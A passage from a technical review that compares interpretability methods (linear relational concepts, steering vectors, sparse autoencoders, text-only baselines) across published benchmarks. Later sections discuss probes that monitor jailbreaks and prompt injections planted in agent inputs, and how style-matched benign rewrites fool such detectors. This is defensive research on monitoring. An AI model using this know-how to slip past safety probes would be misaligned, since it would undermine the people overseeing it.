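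The average also depends on which relations are in the dataset. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) finds linear maps highly effective for morphology, such as turning "angry" into "angriest". In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) fitted a map from prompts of the form "France is known for", with no information about any specific relation. The higher this map ranked the model's answers for a relation, the better a relational embedding tended to work for it, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations in Olmo-3-7B. They conclude that success depends largely on what the subject's activation already contains. All the scores would therefore probably be higher on a benchmark with more morphological relations and fewer about chief executives, though not necessarily by the same amount.

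### What the significance test leaves out

Chanin and colleagues ran a two-proportion z-test on each of the five splits, which were random halvings of the same data. On Llama2-7B, the new method was significantly more accurate than the SVM in all five. On GPT-J, the difference was significant in only two. The new method was 3.2 points more accurate in one of these (p = 0.007), and the SVM was 3.2 points more accurate in the other (p = 0.008).

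The z-test assumes that the two methods were tested on independent samples of prompts, but both were tested on the same prompts. Ignoring this pairing usually makes a difference look less certain than it is. A paired test would count only the prompts on which exactly one method was right. In the first Llama2-7B split, the new method got about 103 more prompts right than the SVM, out of 3,324, which is a lead of 3.3 standard errors under the published test. If exactly one method was right on, say, 300 prompts, the lead under a paired test would be 103/√300, or about 6 standard errors.

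The test's second assumption, that prompts are independent, has the opposite effect, because a poor France direction will cause errors on many French cities at once. Relations may not be independent either. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) found that a collection of relational maps can be compressed heavily with little loss of accuracy. A better test would resample whole relations and compare the two methods within each. The contradictory results on GPT-J suggest that this would widen the uncertainty considerably. The steering lead is much more certain, because it was at least 9.6 points in every split on both models.

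### The same β gives different pushes

Input averaging did worse at steering than the SVM, by 14 points on Llama2-7B and 20 on GPT-J. This is odd, because differences in means usually steer better than a classifier's weights, and the edit here subtracts one average from another, which should cancel most of what they share.

The likely culprit is the length of the edit. Before subtracting, the researchers scaled both directions to length 1. If the cosine between them is c, the difference has length √(2 − 2c), so similar directions produce a short edit. For Llama2-7B, with β at 0.075, the edit has the following length relative to the activation:

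| Cosine between the two directions | Length of the edit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% |
| 0.75 | 5.3% |
| 0.95 | 2.4% |

Averages for two countries share more than the common offset, since all the examples are city names in similar prompts. If the cosine between them were 0.95, as in the earlier three-number example, the same β would produce an edit less than a quarter as large with input averaging as with a method whose directions are perpendicular. Input averaging's low causality score might then mean only that its edits were too weak.

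The study doesn't report these cosines, so this remains a conjecture. It fits Jorgensen and colleagues' finding of a much stronger offset in GPT-J than in Llama-2 models, since input averaging also fell further behind in GPT-J.

A separate β for each method would remove most of the problem. Chanin and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.005, but they report one value per model and don't say whether they tuned it for each method. The instructions for the released code, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' listing *Linear Relational Concepts* (2023), show no sign of separate tuning. They describe a single benchmark function that runs with default values and returns the scores of every method. The researchers' software library, linear-relational, has a similar setting, and its *Basic usage* documentation advises users to tune it for each model. The examples there use a multiplier of 1.0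 for an edit at one layer and 0.1 for an edit at all layers, which gives an idea of how much the right strength can vary.

The SVM is probably less affected by a shared β. Each SVM separates one country from all the others, so two SVM directions are unlikely to have much in common, and their difference should be close to full length. But the SVM may still need a different strength, because in Sadeghi and Becker's tests, directions that were good detectors could be applied somewhat more strongly before causing the same side effects. Adjusting the strength could close part of a 9-point gap, but is unlikely to close all of it.

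### What each method has to work with

The new method also uses more information than the baselines. Input averaging and the SVM use the subjects' activations and their labels. The new method adds the object activations and the gradients that connect them to the subject activations. This doesn't leak test answers, because all three methods use only the subject's activation at test time. But the comparison doesn't show whether the new method would make better use of the same data. Someone who has only stored activations, or who can't compute gradients through the model, couldn't use the new method.

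Gradients are particularly helpful for steering. The Jacobian measures how changes in the subject's activation affect the activation behind the answer, and the steering test measures whether such a change alters the answer, so a method built from the Jacobian has an advantage on this test. This makes its lead in steering less surprising, but no less useful to anyone who can compute gradients. Using gradients requires extra computation and introduces some instability. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) notes both problems and proposes training a linear map to match the model's output probabilities instead.

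The SVM had its own disadvantage because it lacked an intercept, which can distort its direction. The change from solved examples in training to bare prompts in testing could have helped or harmed any of the three methods. Earlier text alters a city's activation, so every test activation may have shifted relative to the training ones. A shift of δ adds v · δ to each country's score, and none of the methods can correct for it.

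All three methods were restricted to correctly answered prompts. This makes sense for the test, because a model that places Paris in Japan may not represent the fact that Paris is in France. The restriction may be unnecessary for fitting the Jacobian, since *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that relational embeddings fitted on wrongly answered prompts work as well as those fitted on correct ones. A correct answer also doesn't guarantee that the model represents the fact. Chanin and colleagues point out that GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood.

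### Reruns that would test the steering lead

The method's most secure result is its advantage over an intercept-free SVM at steering, which held on both models, in every split, under both ways of scoring, and with or without the changes to the object layer and tokens. It is far less clear that the method steers better than a good average. Four changes to the experiment would help to settle this:

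1. Subtract the mean over all countries from each country's average before scaling. This takes one line of code and no extra data.
2. Choose β separately for each method on held-out prompts, or follow Sadeghi and Becker and compare the methods at equal side effects.
3. Apply the filter P to the centred averages and to the SVM's weights. If they then steer as well as the linear relational concepts, the benefit comes from knowing which directions affect the answer, and the object activations add little.
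4. Count an edit as successful only if the new object becomes the model's top prediction, as Hernandez and colleagues did. They also replaced the subject's whole activation with that of a subject which has the new object, such as a German city's for Paris. That gives an upper bound for steering, which the later study lacks.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, have since run an experiment close to the third of these. They worked with 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each concept, they used Jacobians to find the 128 directions in activation space to which the model's output was most sensitive, then trained a linear probe restricted to combinations of them. They tried 14 steering strengths for every method and chose the best by cross-validation. The score combined how strongly the concept appeared in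 the text with how fluent the text was.

The restriction improved the probes' median steering score by 17% in Llama-3.1-8B, 23% in Mistral-7B, 57% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 118% in Gemma-2-9B. Median detection accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.8% to 90.4%. But the restricted probes often only matched the difference in means, which uses no gradients. One reason may be that the difference in means already points in a direction the model is sensitive to. Moving along it changed the output 26% more than moving the same distance along an ordinary probe's direction, and 90% more than along a random one.

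These results suggest that the lead over the SVM would remain in a fair rerun, and that a centred average with its own β would close much of the gap between input averaging and linear relational concepts. However, Shafran and Geva steered open-ended text, while Chanin and colleagues asked for a specific fact in a fixed kind of sentence. Shafran and Geva also found that the direction that best promotes a concept varies greatly with context, with cosines below 0.2 between contexts in most of their models. An averaged Jacobian should therefore be more useful when all the prompts are similar, as they are within one relation.

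For detection, the closest thing to a rerun with centred averages comes from models that answer questions about pictures. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) adapted linear relational concepts to such models. They ask the model a question, such as which word best describes an object's colour, and compute the Jacobian of its answer with respect to the activations for the object's part of the picture. They use the Jacobian directly, without inverting it, to compute how each activation entry affects the score of a word such as "yellow". One of their baselines assigns a picture to the class with the nearest mean. Comparing distances cancels any common offset, so this baseline avoids the flaw of plain input averaging.

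These are the accuracies with 16 training examples, when choosing among four options:

| Concept | Nearest class mean | Trained linear probe | Jacobian method | The model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 49.4% | 55.0% | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Material | 59.9% | 63.6% | 78.9% | 89.5% |
| Shape | 39.9% | 51.9% | 65.5% | 74.2% |
| Activity | 70.3% | 80.3% | 84.9% | 90.2% |
| Object name | 84.0% | 86.8% | 78.7% | 82.3% |

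The Jacobian method clearly outperforms both baselines on colour, material and shape, so uncentred averages don't fully explain its advantage there. On object names, the two baselines beat both the Jacobian method and the model's own answers. A picture of a taxi contains plenty of evidence that it shows a taxi, and a simple method can pick this up from a few labelled examples. The taxi's colour is a smaller part of the activation, and the Jacobian method uses the question to find it. De Senneville and colleagues also report that the Jacobian method steers better than the baselines with 256 times fewer training images, which supports the view that gradients help most when labelled examples are scarce.

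## Sparse autoencoders and trained directions against simple baselines

Every method so far starts from a named concept and labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder starts from neither. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. Its encoder converts an activation a into a much longer list of feature values z, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from them:

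z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets small values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖a − â‖² plus a penalty on the number of non-zero features, so only a small share of the dictionary is active on any token. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for one recognisable concept. Every feature has an encoder vector, which serves as the filter, and a decoder vector, which serves as the pattern. Researchers normally detect with the encoder vector and steer with the decoder vector. The features have no names at first, so a language model usually reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a short label for it.

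Training such a dictionary takes much more compute than taking an average. Researchers had mostly judged dictionaries by how well they reconstructed activations, but two studies from early 2025 compared them with simple baselines, and the autoencoders performed poorly in both.

### AxBench

Wu and colleagues tested Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters at two layers each. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from the labels of an existing autoencoder's features. This should have favoured the autoencoder, because every concept already had a feature.

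Each concept had 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the 72 positives by answering instructions and working the concept into each answer. The 72 negatives, which all concepts shared, were Gemma's answers to other instructions. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the examples for one concept cost under one cent. But different models wrote the positives and negatives, and the two sets often covered different subject areas, so a classifier could partly separate them by recognising GPT-4o-mini's style.

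The test set has about 72 examples per concept, including hard negatives that make this less useful. To write them, GPT-4o-mini listed words related to the concept, kept those with several meanings, and used each in an unrelated sense. For a concept about baseball, a hard negative might describe a bat asleep in a cave. The same model wrote the positives, and the hard negatives share some of their vocabulary but aren't about the concept.

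The table gives averages over the four layers. Steering scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Trained rank-1 direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
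| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |

For the prompting row, in the detection test, a language model rated each passage for the concept. In the steering test, an instruction to include the concept came before each request. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and trains a small set of added weights.

The differences between the top three detectors are not statistically significant. The word-count classifier, a logistic regression with no access to Gemma, scores only 0.028 below the best of them and about the same as the better of the two autoencoder methods. Wu and colleagues say it exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. Whatever the cause, an AUROC of 0.917 on this benchmark is weak evidence that a feature detects anything more than vocabulary.

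The difference in means, which is computed from activations, has a clearer advantage over word counts when the concept is rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives, which left about 1% of the examples positive, and computed F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged passages that have the concept) and recall (the share of passages with the concept that get flagged). At layer 10 of the smaller model, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for the difference in means, from 0.88 to 0.53 for word counts, and from 0.77 to 0.28 for features chosen by label. Two detectors with similar AUROCs can therefore perform quite differently in practice.

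### A trained direction wins at steering

For steering, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each method and concept, chose the best on five instructions, and scored it on five others. This avoids using a single shared strength, which made the comparison between linear relational concepts and input averaging harder to interpret.

The difference in means beat the label-chosen feature on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half. The margin was clear at layer 10 of the smaller model (0.297 against 0.177) and slight at layer 31 of the larger one (0.158 against 0.140). The paper's main result, that simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, therefore holds on average, but only narrowly in the later layers. Both methods score very low on a scale that goes up to 2.

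Among the directions, the clear winner was not a simple baseline. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, scored more than twice as much as the difference in means. It trains one vector w to detect and steer at the same time:

1. Score every token of a training passage by its dot product with w, replacing negative scores with zero.
2. Average the k highest scores, and add that multiple of w to the activation at every token.
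3. Adjust w to make the passage more probable under the steered model, with a penalty on the scores outside the top k.

Because of the second step, the vector has a strong effect only on passages where it also detects something. A vector trained only for steering, by making the positive examples more probable, detected concepts reasonably well (0.912) but had the lowest steering score (0.026).

The probe's low steering score fits the earlier finding that good detectors can be poor steering vectors. The *AxBench* probe also has no intercept, which may have tilted its direction towards the common offset.

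### Probing 113 datasets

A word-count classifier might do unusually well on text that GPT-4o-mini wrote on request. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) instead used 113 existing datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page, a sentence is grammatical, or an athlete plays basketball. They read the activation at the last token of each text, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

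Their autoencoder probes used labels. For each dataset, they computed every feature's mean in the two classes, kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest difference, and trained a logistic regression on those. The first step is a difference in means of features instead of activations. They reasoned that a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample.

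The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations, logistic regression on their principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, each with ten settings to choose from. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its test score. They did this once with only the baselines available and once with the autoencoder probes added. The difference between the two scores measures how much a practitioner would gain from having autoencoders. They didn't just compare the best autoencoder probe with the best baseline on the test set, because with enough autoencoders to choose from, one will win by luck.

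With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the selection picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. This isn't surprising, since plenty of data leaves little for a good set of features to improve. But harder conditions didn't help either:

| Condition | What varied | Average effect of autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No improvement |
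| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positives | No improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No improvement over logistic regression |
| Changed test texts | Eight datasets, for example with the test texts translated | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression.

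The translated texts show one way a feature can fail. The best single feature for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers tried translations of the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English words and not at all to the French. It was closer to a feature for the English phrase than to one for living rooms.

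### What a stronger baseline did to the gains

According to Kantamneni and colleagues, an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. The autoencoder probes used each feature's highest value across all tokens in the text, and the baseline probes did the same with each entry of the raw activation.

This sounds like equal treatment, but it isn't. A feature is zero on most tokens, so its maximum picks out the place where the concept occurs. A single entry of a raw activation usually has no meaning of its own, and its maximum over a text is mostly noise. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that this baseline performs poorly and built a better one. It learns two vectors, q and v, and scores a text by

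score = Σ wₜ (aₜ · v)

where aₜ is the activation at token t, and the weights wₜ add up to 1 and grow with aₜ · q. In effect, q learns which tokens matter and v learns what to look for there.

The share of datasets on which the autoencoder probes won changed as follows:

| Autoencoder probes | Baselines | Autoencoder wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
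| Better of the two, by validation | Last token or learned weights, by validation | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent gain disappeared once the baseline could also use the whole text. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the whole rise and fall comes from a few datasets. They correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper reports a sample of 60.

### Where to read the activations

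Sadeghi and Becker measured how much the reading position matters for a simple direction. They fitted their regularised discriminants to last-token activations, then scored new texts either at the last token or by the highest score of any token. Wu and colleagues define detection in *AxBench* by the highest token score, although their results section describes taking the mean of the token scores. For a third version, Sadeghi and Becker averaged the activations over the tokens and refitted the direction to those averages.

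| Concept | Model | Last token | Highest-scoring token | Averaged activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | 0.865 | 0.950 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.956 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.989 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | 0.890 | 0.983 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | 0.928 | 0.991 |

Taking the highest-scoring token lowered AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 every time. One reason to expect a drop is that a single stray token can decide the result. If each token of a negative text had a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a text of 100 tokens would have a 63% chance of a false alarm. Averaging was slightly better than using the last token for sentiment, which is spread over a whole review, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was slightly worse for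 truthfulness.

These losses are larger than the 0.028 gap between the difference in means and word counts in *AxBench*, so a ranking of methods could easily depend on the reading position. But they don't show that Wu and colleagues handicapped their baselines by this much. *AxBench* computed its directions from the activations at all tokens, while Sadeghi and Becker fitted a direction at the last token and applied it at positions it wasn't fitted on. They did not test a direction fitted on all tokens.

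### Subspaces and the average they surround

One direction may not be enough to represent a broad concept such as "animal", which covers lions, owls and salmon. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on six such concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences for each item within a concept. Each sentence ended with the item's name ("The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt"), and the researchers took the activation just before that word.

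Most of the methods describe a concept as a flat region of activation space, the set of points

s = b + L q

where b is the mean activation of the concept's examples, the columns of L are between 1 and 16 learned directions, and q says how far to go along each. To test a region, the researchers drew random points from it and moved the model's activation h part of the way towards each point:

h′ = (1 − α) h + α s

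The grading followed *AxBench*, with diversity added as a fourth grade, so a method that always produced lions would lose points.

The control keeps the centre b but discards the learned directions, sampling evenly in all directions around b instead. This tests whether L adds anything to the average.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even sampling around the centre | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
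| Principal components | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Linear probe's directions | 1.54 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| Differences between class means | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| One difference in means, no centre | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Autoencoder features, no centre | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

On Gemma-3-1B, the control nearly matches the learned subspaces, so the average accounts for most of their performance. On the other three models, the control does much worse. Which directions the subspaces contain seems to matter much less. In every model, the five methods that learn directions around the centre are within 0.10 of each other, and principal components, which use no labels for the individual items, do about as well as the probe.

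The control's poor results on the larger models may overstate the value of the learned directions. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and random noise spread over all of them is 32 times as long as noise of the same size per dimension in a four-dimensional subspace. Noise that long could by itself make the model's text incoherent. The fluency scores fit this explanation in two models. The control got 0.64 out of 2 on Llama and 0.27 on Qwen, while the learned subspaces got at least 1.5. On Gemma-3-27B, the control's text stayed fairly fluent (1.62) but seldom mentioned the concept. Steering towards the centre without noise would be a cleaner test of the average.

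The centre b is a plain input average, but its common offset does no harm here. Moving part of the way towards s means adding α(s − h), and the offset cancels because h contains it too.

The same step causes a problem for the single difference in means and the autoencoder features. They have no centre, so s contains no offset, and moving the activation halfway towards s would remove half of its offset. The coefficients q also come from a bell curve around zero, so half of the samples point away from the concept if this rule applies unchanged to single directions, as Appapogu and colleagues imply. They also tried adding single directions in the usual way, but the output often collapsed onto a few items. The low scores for these two methods in the table are therefore poor evidence against single directions in general. Appapogu and colleagues attribute much of the subspaces' advantage to the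 centre.

### Equal access to labels

A common defence of autoencoders is that the comparison is unfair, because the difference in means gets labelled examples of the concept and the autoencoder doesn't. *AxBench* tested this directly. Using the 144 training examples to choose the feature raised its AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed 90% of the gap to the difference in means. The defence is therefore largely right about detection in that benchmark. Some of the original gap reflects bad labels rather than bad features. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

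But autoencoders don't outperform the baselines even with equal access to labels. In the tests on 113 datasets, the autoencoder probes and the baselines had the same labels, and the autoencoder probes brought no average gain. In *AxBench*, using labels to choose features also didn't improve steering, and the score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the steering result. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature of a Gemma-2-9B autoencoder, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active and checked how well this predicted each tag. They dropped tags with too few posts, dropped features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. When they tuned the steering strength separately for each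 pair, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, where LoRA scored roughly 0.6 on this model and features chosen by their automatic labels scored 0.14 to 0.19.

The steering procedure doesn't explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen fixed the feature's value at a chosen level, whereas Wu and colleagues added its decoder vector, but 100 random features with their automatic labels scored about equally badly under both procedures. Better labels don't fully explain the improvement either, because the selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels.

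Much of the improvement probably comes from the freedom to choose concepts. Wu and colleagues fixed the concept first and then looked for a feature. Jørgensen and Hansen searched all combinations and kept those that matched best, so the autoencoder has an excellent feature for each of their concepts. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts, which suggests they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen compared their results with the published *AxBench* scores and didn't compute a difference in means for the new tags, so that method might have improved just as much. Their study shows that some features steer well, but not that a person who wants to steer towards a given concept should prefer an autoencoder to an average.

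Appapogu and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features with the single difference in means on the same concepts, using labels to choose the features. The features scored 0.02 to 0.15 higher on three of the four models and lower on Gemma-3-1B. The missing centre hurt both methods' scores, so this comparison is fairer than the one with the subspaces. However, the two methods look about equal, because scores vary by 0.2 to 0.35 between concepts and data splits, and the autoencoder could use up to 16 features and the better of two sampling methods.

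Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed a score for choosing features by their effect on the output instead of by when they are active. Jørgensen and Hansen used this score to filter their features, but removing the filter made only a modest difference. Their results therefore depended mostly on matching features to human tags, though choosing features by the output score alone could give different results.

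### Prompting as a rival

Jørgensen and Hansen also object to prompting as a baseline, because a chat model's training teaches it to follow instructions. Prompting's scores depend heavily on the model. In *AxBench*, prompting scored about 0.7 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.07 on the 9-billion one. Appapogu and colleagues found that prompting scored 0.98 on Gemma-3-1B, far below the subspaces, because the model often failed to include the requested concept. On their three larger models, prompting beat every other method.

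Whether this makes prompting an unfair baseline depends on the claim being tested. If steering is offered as a practical way to control a model, it has to work better than a prompt, regardless of how the model learned to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen largely concede this, and describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model that is less useful in production. But a prompt provides no vector, so its score can't be used to judge which direction best represents a concept. The objection also doesn't affect the comparison between autoencoders and the difference in means.

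### Finding concepts nobody has named

The best argument for autoencoders is that their dictionaries may contain features that nobody thought to look for. A difference in means, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, requires someone to name the concept and collect examples. Benchmarks that start from a list of concepts can't measure this advantage of autoencoders.

Kantamneni and colleagues looked at two discoveries of this kind. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, one feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops. This led them to a flaw in the data, in which the ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones more often in a space. In CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for bad grammar kept responding to sentences labelled as correct, many of which were ungrammatical. By a majority vote of three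 language models, 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 were wrong.

Logistic regression could have led to both discoveries. When the researchers ran a classifier for ChatGPT text over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. A classifier trained on CoLA also flagged mislabelled sentences. But in both cases the researchers tried logistic regression after the autoencoder had shown them what to look for, and a flaw in a classifier's top examples is easier to recognise when you already know what it is.

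On the mislabelled sentences in CoLA, the single feature matched the corrected labels considerably more often than logistic regression did. One likely reason is that logistic regression was trained on the wrong labels, while the autoencoder learned its feature without labels. The two were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

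A classifier gives one direction for everything that separates two sets of texts, while a sparse autoencoder can break the difference into several features to inspect separately. This helps only if the features represent what they appear to. The best feature for identifying headlines from Obama's presidency had an AUROC of 0.78 and responded to strings of numbers. A fair test of discovery would use datasets with unreported flaws, give some researchers the features and others the top-scoring texts from a simple classifier, and count the flaws each group finds.

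## Classifiers that see only the text

Input averaging, linear SVMs and sparse autoencoder probes all use a model's activations. A method that outperforms them makes better use of activations, but it and the others might all be detecting something that a classifier could find by counting words. This is a real possibility, since the word-count classifier in *AxBench* nearly matched the best directions. Researchers check for it with a text-only baseline, a classifier that gets the same examples and labels as the probe but has no access to the model.

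A network computes its activations from the text, so they can't hold more information about the text than the text itself does. They can only make that information easier to use. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, compare this to decryption. An encrypted document carries the same information about its topic as the plain version, but only the plain version is useful to someone without the key. A text-only baseline measures how much of this processing a concept needs. If counting words gets the same score as a probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the network has made the information easier to use.

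### From word counts to sentence embeddings

The simplest text-only baseline represents each text as a list of counts, one for each word in the vocabulary. Logistic regression then learns a weight for each word. The counts discard word order, but also counting pairs of adjacent words recovers a little of it, enough to distinguish "not bad" from "bad".

Common words such as "the" dominate raw counts. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, corrects for this by multiplying each count by a measure of how rare the word is:

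weight = (count in this text) × log(N / number of texts that contain the word)

where N is the number of training texts. If N is 1,000, a word found in 900 texts gets a factor of 0.11, and a word found in 10 gets 4.6. One use of the rare word then counts about 44 times as much. Software packages differ in the details, and many also dampen the effect of repeating a word.

A classifier can count short sequences of characters, typically three to five long, instead of whole words. "Hack", "hacker" and "hacking" then share entries such as "hac" and "hack", whereas a word count treats them as unrelated. Counting character sequences was the strongest text-only baseline in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), a study of probes for harmful requests. It reached an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.679 for single words.

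Averaged word vectors use a fixed vector for each word, the same wherever the word appears. Belinkov lists such vectors among the common reference points for probes. The average over a text's words e₁ to e_n becomes the input to a linear classifier with weights w, whose score is

w · (e₁ + … + e_n) / n = (w · e₁ + … + w · e_n) / n

This classifier also adds up one weight per word, but the weight of a word with vector e has to be w · e. Words with similar vectors get similar weights, which lets the classifier handle a word that never occurred in its training examples.

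Averaging word vectors is easy to confuse with input averaging, which averages over many examples of a concept to produce a direction. Averaging word vectors combines the words of a single text into features for that text, which still need a classifier. Some of the studies described earlier also averaged activations over the tokens of one text. This is more like averaging word vectors, but activations depend on context, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have different average activations even though their average word vectors are the same.

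A sentence embedding comes from a separate neural network trained to turn a whole sentence or passage into one vector. It can reflect word order and paraphrase, so in principle it is a stronger baseline than TF-IDF, but it often does no better.

### Where the words nearly suffice

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and moved them to other models without using any labels from those models. As a check, they trained a TF-IDF classifier on single words and pairs, with up to 10,000 entries. For toxicity it had about 5,000 labelled messages, of which 7.5% were toxic. These are the AUROCs:

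| Concept | TF-IDF | Probe on its original model | Probe moved to Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.952 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.932 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.975 | 0.966 |
| Content moderation | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.836 |

Lee and Kondor compare TF-IDF with the moved probes, but moving a probe lowers its accuracy somewhat, so the original probes are a better test of how useful activations are. Even the original probes don't beat TF-IDF on jailbreaking, where users try to persuade a model to break its safety rules. On sentiment they score 0.14 higher than TF-IDF, probably because phrases such as "not bad" matter more there.

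The researchers then removed every test text that contained any of the 50 words most useful to TF-IDF. TF-IDF's AUROC for toxicity fell from 0.904 to 0.751, while the moved probe's rose slightly, from 0.951 to 0.969. The test puts TF-IDF at a disadvantage by design, because it removes the words most useful to that classifier and not those most useful to the probe. The researchers couldn't run it for jailbreaking, because every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of the 50 words. They also built test sets in which the two classes had similar vocabularies. On these, the moved probe scored higher than TF-IDF for toxicity (0.852 to 0.706) but still lower for jailbreaking (0.778 to 0.828).

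Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with linear SVMs in *False Sense of Security*. They trained each SVM on last-layer activations to separate one set of malicious prompts from one set of ordinary prompts, and accuracy on held-out prompts from the same sets exceeded 98%. Naive Bayes, a classical method that multiplies the probabilities of the words in each class, scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

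They next asked GPT-4o to make the malicious prompts harmless while keeping their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The SVMs still flagged 63% to 92% of these as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the SVMs correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The SVMs had evidently learned the style in which people write malicious prompts for test sets.

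This doesn't prove that the activations lack a direction for harm. The SVMs' training data included no harmless questions in that style, so training didn't penalize relying on the style. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) shows how much the choice of negatives matters. It studies probes that check whether an AI agent has just read a planted instruction, for example in an email, using about 23,000 simulated agent runs for each of six models. In the usual evaluation, the negatives are other moments in the same attacked conversations.

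Kale and Vishwanath's baseline was a logistic regression on seven numbers, four for the position in the conversation and three for text lengths. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, while the probes reached 0.97 to 1.00. Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run without the planted text, and the baseline's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. The standard probes still ranked attacks above their twins fairly well, with a median AUROC of 0.87 in applications they had been trained on, but at the default threshold they flagged 80% of the twins.

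A better-regularised classifier trained on the same data flagged 59% of the twins. After the researchers added clean twins and harmless text in the attacks' format to the training data, it flagged 17%, and the AUROC rose to 0.98. The activations had already contained the relevant information. A TF-IDF baseline could have missed the original flaw because it measures word use and doesn't record position in a conversation. The choice of text-only baseline therefore has to depend on how the dataset was built.

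### Where probes pull ahead

Teachers use Bloom's taxonomy to sort questions into six levels of difficulty, from remembering a fact to creating something new. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, tested whether activations reflect these levels. They took 1,128 questions, 188 per level, from two educational datasets. They then trained logistic regression on the last token's activation at each layer of four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used six-fold cross-validation throughout, so each question was in a test set once.

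| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7% |
| Sentence embeddings | 62% |
| TF-IDF | 73% |
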